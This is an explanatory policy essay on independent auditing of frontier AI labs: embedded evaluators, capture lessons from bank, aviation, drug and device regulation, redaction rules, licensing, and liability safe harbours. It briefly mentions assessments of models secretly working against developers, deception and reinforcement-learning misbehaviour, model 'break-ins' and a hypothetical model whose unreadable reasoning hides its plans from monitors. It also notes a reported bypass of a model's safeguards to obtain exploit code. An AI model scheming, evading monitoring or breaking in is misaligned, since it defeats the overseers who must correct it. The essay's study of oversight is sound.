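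The federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as the state examiners did. State examiners then offset some of those downgrades by upgrading banks more often. During the federal examiners' turns, banks also reported worse loans and lower profits, and they held more capital to absorb losses. In states where the gap between the two supervisors was wider, banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government aid. That last result is a correlation, and a weak local economy could contribute to both lenient ratings and failures.

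The gap seems to arise because state examiners gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources, rather than because of corruption. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that state examiners went easy on banks in the hope of jobs there. An examiner who can see what a downgrade would do to a town has an honest reason to hesitate. An evaluator at Anthropic might hesitate similarly if she thought a harsh report would mainly help a less careful rival.

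Both kinds of examiner only visit the banks, so the study doesn't show how having a permanent desk at a company affects an evaluator's judgment. But regulators could copy its design by having two evaluators with different employers take turns at Halden and use the same scale. A lasting gap between their verdicts would show that at least one was biased. Finding out which would take more evidence, such as later incidents.

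### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

The FAA goes further than embedding outsiders. It doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than FAA officials do, but the manufacturer pays their salaries.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* that Boeing had concealed crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, its customers and pilots.

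In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging.

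Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve new representatives individually and assign its own safety advisers to them. Companies may not interfere with the representatives' work or stop them from talking to the agency. The law also restricts delegation for new safety-critical features, penalises manufacturers that hide information about them, and protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems.

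The reform didn't remove the underlying conflict. An expert panel created by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had made it harder for managers to retaliate against the representatives, but thought managers could still do so through decisions about salaries and furloughs.

None of the main AI plans would let a company's own staff certify a model for the state. But an embedded evaluator relies on those staff, whose careers depend on the company, to tell her where to look.

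### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, which Mikita Balesni also worked on. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed both of them and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. The three said in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over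 AI risks* (2026). Korbak and Balesni believe OpenAI actually fired them for pressing safety concerns.

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three fired researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter. The company denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continued work with outside researchers.

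Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees more guarded with evaluators. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. He is a party to the dispute, but the fear is plausible. Engineers who don't know exactly what they may tell an evaluator will probably say very little.

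A clear rule on what employees may share with auditors would help. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its staff may share information with METR's embedded team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for a few named categories. This gives employees a simple default, although they also have to trust the company to honour it.

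### What the companies have allowed so far

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, meaning the design of their neural networks. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a good reason. Other METR staff can't see the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

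METR has the best terms of any of Anthropic's evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. Those in the third also get employee-like access.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and freedom to publish. Testing a new partner before trusting it with secrets is sensible, but SecureBio has a reason to be gentle because it knows Anthropic will read the review before deciding whether to move SecureBio up a tier.

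A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out what the company's four assessors would do. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will assess OpenAI's own tests of whether its models deceive or manipulate people. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire will monitor training and help fix faults. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it looks more like consultancy than outside scrutiny.

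The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long? | Continuing, if Anthropic keeps Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| What may they see? | Most of what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety documents |
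| Whom may they question? | Staff generally, within the named limits | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; OpenAI must join in before any substantive talk with others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| What may they publish? | Their own findings, with redactions in narrow categories | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | A report on released models only; OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information |

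Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read Slack, where employees message one another. She thinks interviews with employees matter because they help outsiders discover what they have overlooked. OpenAI admits that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

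The largest gap is that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, an omission Zvi points out. Amodei described checking this as the main job of embedded evaluators. Without it, OpenAI's programme is closer to a set of evaluations than to an audit.

Transluce's publication terms also have a weakness. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results. The summer's break-ins showed that the model the public most needs to hear about may be one it can't use.

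OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and Transluce can ask for more access. Transluce will say publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and the two plan a broader assessment early in 2027. The November terms fall well short of what Altman promised, though they will look like a cautious start if OpenAI grants much more access for that assessment.

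### Who controls the findings

Ough (2026) reported in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that Amodei had pledged that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters, citing people familiar with the talks, says both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October. Three days later, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened.

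Both companies dispute part of that account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods and conclusions. It confirmed that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

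Evaluators have asked for firmer protection. By October, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter on minimum conditions. Besides the financial rules described earlier, the letter calls for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. METR separately proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose limits on their access.

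The terms evaluators have negotiated usually let them disclose that information was withheld. METR can state publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, provided it doesn't reveal what they cover. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. At Halden, a rule like Apollo's could keep the engineer's remark about untested groups of models out of the report. If Halden refused to confirm the remark, the auditor could report only that refusal and how it limited her conclusions.

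A company can influence a report even if it has no right to block it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They told Reuters that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also acknowledged the goodwill problem that Beim described, saying that they had made some judgment calls with in mind the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after a serious incident.

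METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic is evidence on the other side. METR concluded that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, even as Amodei was calling for a slower pace. Anthropic let this finding appear while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The finding may have been less awkward than it seems, because investors may like to hear that a company is speeding up.

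Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had "redacted a lot" from that report and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he gave two reasons: the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and publishing them might help others go faster. The second reason is a good one if the danger comes from speed, but it also protects Anthropic's lead.

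### Which secrets deserve protection

Some details should stay out of a public report. Instructions for getting a model to help with a biological weapon could cause the harm the audit was meant to prevent. Giving outsiders access to internal systems also gives thieves more people to target. A company also has a legitimate interest in stopping an evaluator from taking its ideas to a rival.

The hard cases are secrets that are also evidence of danger. Suppose Halden discovers that it can train models for 30% less if they stop reasoning in readable English. The method would be valuable to rivals, but it also prevents anyone from reading what Halden 5 is planning. If Halden redacts the method, the auditor can still write that the company has lost an important way of monitoring its model, but readers will have to trust her judgment of how serious that is.

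Small developers have a stronger version of the same complaint. A newcomer's only advantage may be one clever training method, and an evaluator who learns it could be working at the market leader a year later. Hosting evaluators is also a bigger burden for a small lab. Six of them would hardly be noticeable at Anthropic, but they would add a tenth to the headcount of a sixty-person lab. Scheduled visits might be a fairer requirement for such a lab, although the auditor would miss more of what happens between them.

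Reuters reports that the negotiators have discussed having company employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. Monitoring would protect secrets, but it has a serious drawback, because few engineers would speak frankly in front of a monitor. The bar on working inside two companies is easier to defend, but there are so few evaluators that it would leave some companies without a good one. An information barrier between an evaluator's teams, like the one inside METR, provides much of the same protection.

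### Rules for redactions and corrections

If the company decides what counts as a secret, it can withhold an embarrassing finding by calling it one. An opinion column in Financial Express suggests giving the decision to an independent reviewer with security expertise when publication could cause harm. The public would still see the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions, and whether the evaluator and the company seriously disagreed.

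A public official could be that reviewer, as under the FRONTIER Act. Transluce has a weaker substitute. It will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about redactions there. Transluce says the committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but it belongs to the foundation behind the company. The committee may catch an executive hiding something from the board, but it has less reason to expose something that would embarrass the whole organisation.

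The column also distinguishes between correcting facts and controlling conclusions. In practice, Halden might get the draft report for 14 days. If the auditor wrote that the model had broken in four times but the logs contained three successes, she would correct the number. If Halden thought "inadequate" was too harsh a word for its safeguards, it could publish a reply, but she would keep the word. She would publish a list of every change she had made at Halden's request. With such a list, readers of the Hugging Face report could have judged whether the changes of emphasis mattered.

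Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. The delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but it needs a deadline. Otherwise, a company could keep a finding secret by being slow to fix the problem.

### Rotation and later jobs

Rotating evaluators limits how attached they can become to the people they check. American law already requires rotation for individuals in financial auditing, though not for whole firms. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the partner in charge of an audit has had to hand it over to another partner after five years.

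An AI evaluator who leaves takes months of knowledge with her, so it would be better to replace a team gradually. If two of six evaluators left each year, nobody would stay for more than three years, and four people who knew the company would always remain. Rotating individuals wouldn't help if the audit firm wanted to please the company, because the newcomers would have the same employer and the same reason to be lenient.

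Limits on later employment deal with a different temptation. A 2004 law bars senior federal bank examiners, for a year after they leave the regulator, from taking a job with a bank they recently examined. Similarly, Sarbanes-Oxley bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year.

OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors also provide for cooling-off periods. Not working for the company she assessed for a year would be a modest sacrifice for an evaluator, since she could still work elsewhere. A ban on working for any frontier developer would be much harder on her, because those companies employ most people in her field, and it might discourage good researchers from becoming evaluators.

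The evidence for these limits on later jobs is weaker than their popularity suggests. Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs that the hope of future jobs made bank examiners lenient, and found none. A short ban is still worth having because it has few drawbacks and makes the evaluator's findings easier to trust. But if AI evaluators resemble bank examiners, more of their leniency will come from sympathy with the company's situation and from understaffing, which a ban would not address.

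## What a failed audit leads to

The US government has already forced a frontier model off the market without an audit or published criteria. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, with strong safeguards against misuse. It also gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone.

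### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his concerns to the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including its own foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it cut off every user.

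Anthropic thought the order was unjustified. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problems had led to the controls. Outsiders can't easily judge between them, because Anthropic ran the comparison itself and complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

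The two sides settled the matter by negotiating. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help its evaluators, and computing power for testing and research. It had worked with the government before, so it may not have made these promises in exchange for the licence. But a newcomer under the same kind of order would have much less to offer.

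OpenAI was next, releasing its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June to about 20 partners that Washington had approved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Altman reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI went along with the request but said this shouldn't become the normal way to release a model, according to Telegraph India's *Sol searching*.

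The legal basis for the Fable order was weak. The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters saying they need an export licence, usually to keep chip technology from China. Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and on a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says nobody had used these grounds before to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

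Answering a foreigner's question may not count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user never sees the model's weights or code, and that the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Officials could reply that a rival can collect a model's answers and use them to train a copy. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court has decided whether such answers are exports, so the government could try the same thing again.

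### A licence with no stated requirements

In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball argued that the government had created a licensing system without saying what a company must do to get a licence. Ball had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and was about to join OpenAI. The executive order of 2 June described its testing framework as voluntary, but Ball thought that in practice companies now needed approval. He doubted that officials knew what would satisfy them, and predicted that they would refuse every general release until they had a standard.

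Ball's prediction failed, because Lutnick allowed Fable 5 to return a few days later. But Lutnick published no standard, so the next developer couldn't learn from his decision how to get the same result. Competitors can also abuse an undefined power. Amazon had little reason to harm Anthropic, in which it holds a large stake, but a later complaint could come from a direct rival.

Ball accepts that the danger is real and that the government has to do something, but he objects to the delay and uncertainty. A developer recovers much of the cost of training a model in the first few months after release, before rivals catch up, so each week of waiting is expensive. Developers also learn how to improve their safeguards by watching real customers use the model, which they can't do while it is withheld.

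Anthropic has since proposed part of a standard. It would score any technique for getting round a model's safeguards on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it make possible?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find it?

If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first question, and an official using the scale would have struggled to justify a worldwide shutdown. The scale would be more useful than no criteria, but Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If the government adopted it, large AI companies would have helped decide when the government may stop them.

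Amodei has not objected to the government's power to block unsafe models. On the day of the order, his company repeated that the government should have this power, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Ball and Amodei therefore agree that companies need to know the rules in advance, though Ball would rather have private auditors certify companies than have officials approve each model.

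Anthropic's proposed process for stopping a model would be slow. Under a draft bill it circulated to congressional offices in the autumn, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, using an independent evaluator's assessment to support the request. The court could also stop a company from using a model internally. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the power is substantial and that a court should guard against its abuse.

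thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that some AI disasters can't be undone, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He also points out that the government would depend on an evaluator that the developer had probably chosen. He is right that a court hearing is a poor first step when a model is already attacking outside systems. But the Fable order shows how much damage an official can do with no hearing at all. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order is a reasonable compromise, since it lets the Secretary act quickly but requires a further decision to keep the model offline.

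### From a public report to a halt

Most faults won't justify a halt. Suppose the auditor of Halden, the invented company from earlier sections, reports that Halden 5's safeguards are inadequate. A law could attach several milder consequences to that finding.

The simplest response to a failed audit is to publish the result. Ball expects that few large companies would use models from an uncertified lab, and that insurers would be wary of covering one. This commercial pressure should work for harms that customers would suffer themselves. A bank might drop Halden if its model leaked account details, but the bank has less reason to care that the same model could help a stranger make a weapon.

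The law could also require Halden to repair the fault by a deadline. Anthropic's new filter took about two weeks, so repairs can be quick. But Halden might block only the attack the auditor used and leave similar ones open, so the auditor would need to test the repair with attacks Halden hadn't seen.

It is hard to set one maximum fine for companies of very different sizes. The Illinois maximum of $1 million for a first violation would mean almost nothing to a market leader with revenue of $50 billion a year, which takes in that much in about ten minutes. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day would take 0.7% of the leader's revenue, but more than all of Halden's, which is about $820,000 a day. An official could set a lower fine for Halden, but a maximum based on a share of revenue would do more to restrain the leader and less to frighten its small competitors.

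A company that failed could instead lose benefits such as government contracts or protection from lawsuits. Ball likes this approach because it could make audits nearly unavoidable without a legal requirement. It would work less well on a company that sells nothing to the government and doesn't expect anyone to sue.

The last resort is to block a model's release or withdraw it. A block is only useful if the company can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require developers of advanced systems to keep a working way to shut them down (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). But a block hurts people who use the model for good purposes, too. Just Security reports that the June order also cut off allied countries, which had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

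Some legislators want to punish people as well as companies. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) quotes Representative Ro Khanna's call for mandatory liability and criminal penalties for developers whose AI does illegal things. A manager who might go to prison would take an audit seriously, but might also avoid asking the auditor to look for anything that could become evidence.

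### Drug reviews before and after deadlines

A power to block releases raises the objection behind Sacks's "DMV" remark, that models would wait in a queue while competitors moved ahead. Drug approval is the usual example of such delay. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system, but companies spend most of that time running clinical trials. The regulator's final review is much shorter, and the United States has shortened it further.

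Until 1992, taxes paid for the Food and Drug Administration's reviewers, and the agency had too few of them. That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which made drug companies pay a fee with each application. The agency used the money to hire more reviewers and in return accepted deadlines. It aimed to decide 90% of urgent applications within six months and 90% of ordinary ones within 12 months, later cut to 10.

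GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for ordinary new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993, when the fees had just begun, to 14 months in 2001. Review therefore doesn't have to mean years of waiting. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons rose only slightly, from about 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before the law to about 3.5% in the eight years after.

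But deadlines may have made some decisions worse. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that approvals clustered in the last weeks before each deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the final two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the agency's most serious warning label.

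Those figures are imprecise because withdrawals are rare, and the true ratio for withdrawals could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 28. Harder cases may also take longer, so drugs decided at the last minute may have been riskier from the start. Agency staff challenged the study's data, but a later study by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. The evidence is cause for concern, but it doesn't show that the agency should abolish deadlines, since patients also suffer when a good drug arrives late.

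The fees also made the agency depend on the industry in a subtler way. Congress has to renew them every five years, and the agency negotiates the deadlines with the industry before each renewal. No company can threaten the reviewer of its own drug with the loss of a fee, but drug companies can bargain over how fast the whole system works. An AI levy with deadlines attached would let AI companies do the same.

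### Breast implants and Europe's private certifiers

In the European Union, by contrast, the manufacturer of a risky medical device, such as an implant, picks and pays a private certifier. National authorities approve the certifiers, and one certificate lets the manufacturer sell throughout the EU. The FRONTIER Act has a similar arrangement, in which a developer would choose among licensed verifiers.

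Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants under a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. For years PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. In March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures, the French regulator inspected the factory and stopped sales. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

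PIP's fraud, for which a French court convicted its founder in 2013, shows that inspectors who see only what a company has prepared can miss a very large deception. Because PIP deceived its inspectors, the case doesn't prove that TÜV Rheinland went easy on a client. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices themselves, though they had to act on signs of trouble. A French appeal court nevertheless held TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, victims couldn't sue a licensed AI verifier for negligence alone.

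There is better evidence that some certifiers were lenient. In 2012 reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph posed as the manufacturer of a fictitious hip implant with serious design flaws and approached several certifiers. Some were apparently willing to approve it, and a manufacturer needed approval from only one.

The EU responded in 2017 with a stricter regulation, which took full effect in May 2021. Certifiers must now visit factories without warning at least once every five years, and test samples. Every certifier also had to reapply for permission to work, and teams of national and European experts examined each one. Europe had around 80 certifiers at the time of the PIP scandal, but only about 20 had qualified when the new rules took effect.

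A backlog followed, and by October 2022 manufacturers had received 1,990 of the 8,120 certificates they had applied for under the new regulation. Many waited more than a year. The EU feared that hospitals would run out of essential devices, so in 2023 it decided to let devices with old certificates stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk.

That extension helped patients who relied on existing devices, but it also kept devices that had passed only the weaker checks on the market for years longer, even though the original rule was meant to end lenient certification. A company with a new device got no extension and had to wait for one of the few certifiers while its established competitors kept selling, which made it harder for new products to compete.

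### Strict licensing and the length of the queue

A small shortage of auditors can cause long delays. Suppose four licensed teams each complete one AI audit a month, or 48 a year in total, which is enough to cover the 40 models developers submit each year. If the government then raises its standard for auditors and one team loses its licence, the other three can complete only 36 audits a year, and the backlog grows by four models a year. After three years, 12 models are waiting, and a newly submitted one will wait about four months for its audit to start.

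The three remaining teams may do much better audits, and the fourth may have deserved to lose its licence. But the delay hurts Halden more than the market leader, which can sell its existing models while it waits. Halden spends $700 million a year on research, so in four months it spends over $230 million with no new model to show investors. Strict licensing of auditors therefore reduces corrosive capture but can raise barriers to entry, even if no large company asked for this.

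The government could reserve some auditors' time for newcomers and train more auditors before it raises the standard. Drug law helps small companies by waiving the fee on a first application. Europe had to choose the worst option, which was to let existing products keep their old certificates while new ones faced the full delay.

### What a 30-day review would cost

The 30-day reviews in several of the American plans are much shorter than the 10 months for a drug, but they may take up a larger share of the product's most profitable period. If Halden 5 will earn most of its money in the first six months after training, before rivals catch up, a 30-day wait takes up a sixth of that period. A drug company that waits 10 months may then have ten years or more of protected sales, so it loses less than a twelfth. Halden might be able to reduce its loss by preparing for the release during the 30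 days.

Thirty days is also very little time for the reviewers. Drug reviewers read the results of trials that took years, but AI testers would often have to run the important tests themselves, on a model they had never seen. If drug reviewers made worse decisions near a 10-month deadline, testers with a month are likely to miss things too. Continuous access during training would help, because an embedded evaluator could do much of the work before the 30 days began.

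A legislator also has to decide what happens if the reviewers miss their deadline. A drug company has to wait for approval even if the agency is late. Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill and OpenAI's blueprint, an AI company could release its model anyway. If Congress then cut the reviewers' budget, models would go out unchecked, which is what critics of weak rules fear. If companies had to wait for late reviews, the same cut would keep newcomers out of the market. A deadline alone therefore offers little protection, and the law also needs to guarantee the reviewers' funding.

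One answer is to make the default depend on what the reviewers have already found. If they had found no signs of dangerous capability, the developer could release the model when the 30 days ran out. If early tests had turned up something serious, the release would wait until the reviewers finished, though the developer could ask a court to hurry them. Most developers would then have a date they could plan around.

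### Whether a pass should protect a company in court

Ball suggests a "safe harbor" as one possible reward for companies that volunteer for audits. Victims couldn't sue a certified company over some kinds of harm. An earlier version of his idea kept developers liable if a model escaped during testing and harmed outsiders. California's SB 813, as first introduced in 2025, would also have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The version that became law treats an audit only as evidence.

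The best argument for some protection is that an honest audit can be used against the company that commissioned it. If the auditor warns Halden about a fault and Halden is slow to fix it, a victim's lawyer will show the report to a jury. Without protection, Halden may prefer an auditor who doesn't look very hard, or no auditor at all if the law permits.

Under American law, a government's approval of a product can end the company's liability or leave it in place. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that people generally can't sue under state law over the safety of a medical device that has passed the FDA's fullest review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a musician who had lost part of her arm sue a drug maker, although the FDA had approved the drug's warning label. Congress therefore needs to specify how passing an audit would affect an AI company's liability.

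Cimino cites the federal rules for high-risk devices as an example of federal law overriding state law. The example is awkward for Anthropic because those rules blocked the lawsuit in *Riegel*. But Cimino says Anthropic's draft bill would preserve liability under state common law. In his November essay, which thezvi quotes, Amodei also opposed a safe harbour for companies that merely comply with the law, though he thinks liability alone is not enough.

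*Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) argues that any AI law should affirm that AI companies are responsible for their products. It cites the precedent of 1996, when Congress largely freed websites from liability for what their users posted. That helped the internet to grow, but it also let platforms spread disinformation and content that harmed children. The comparison is loose, because a safe harbour would protect only companies that had passed an audit, while websites were protected without one.

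How much that difference matters depends on the audit. Suppose Halden 5 has a 2% chance each year of causing $500 million in damage that Halden would have to pay for, an expected cost of $10 million a year. A $3 million repair that halved the risk would save Halden an expected $5 million a year, so it would be worth making. But if passing the audit protects Halden from lawsuits over that damage, the repair saves it nothing, and Halden has a financial reason to make it only if the auditor insists.

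The safe harbour would also make a lenient auditor more valuable. Without it, Halden gains little from an auditor who overlooks the fault, since Halden still has to pay if the model causes harm. Halden might even want a strict auditor, who could find the fault before it harmed anyone. With the safe harbour, a clean report is worth $10 million a year to Halden even if the report is false, so Halden would pay more for one, and an auditor would risk more to keep Halden as a client.

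For the largest catastrophes, neither rule gives Halden enough reason to be careful, because it couldn't pay for the damage. For smaller harms, a legislature that wanted to reward audits could offer a limited protection, such as a cap on punitive damages. Those damages punish a company rather than compensate its victims, so victims could still recover their losses. The legislature could offer the cap only when a public body had assigned the auditor, so that Halden would gain nothing by shopping for a lenient one. It could also withdraw the cap from any company that hid information from the auditor or ignored a warning.
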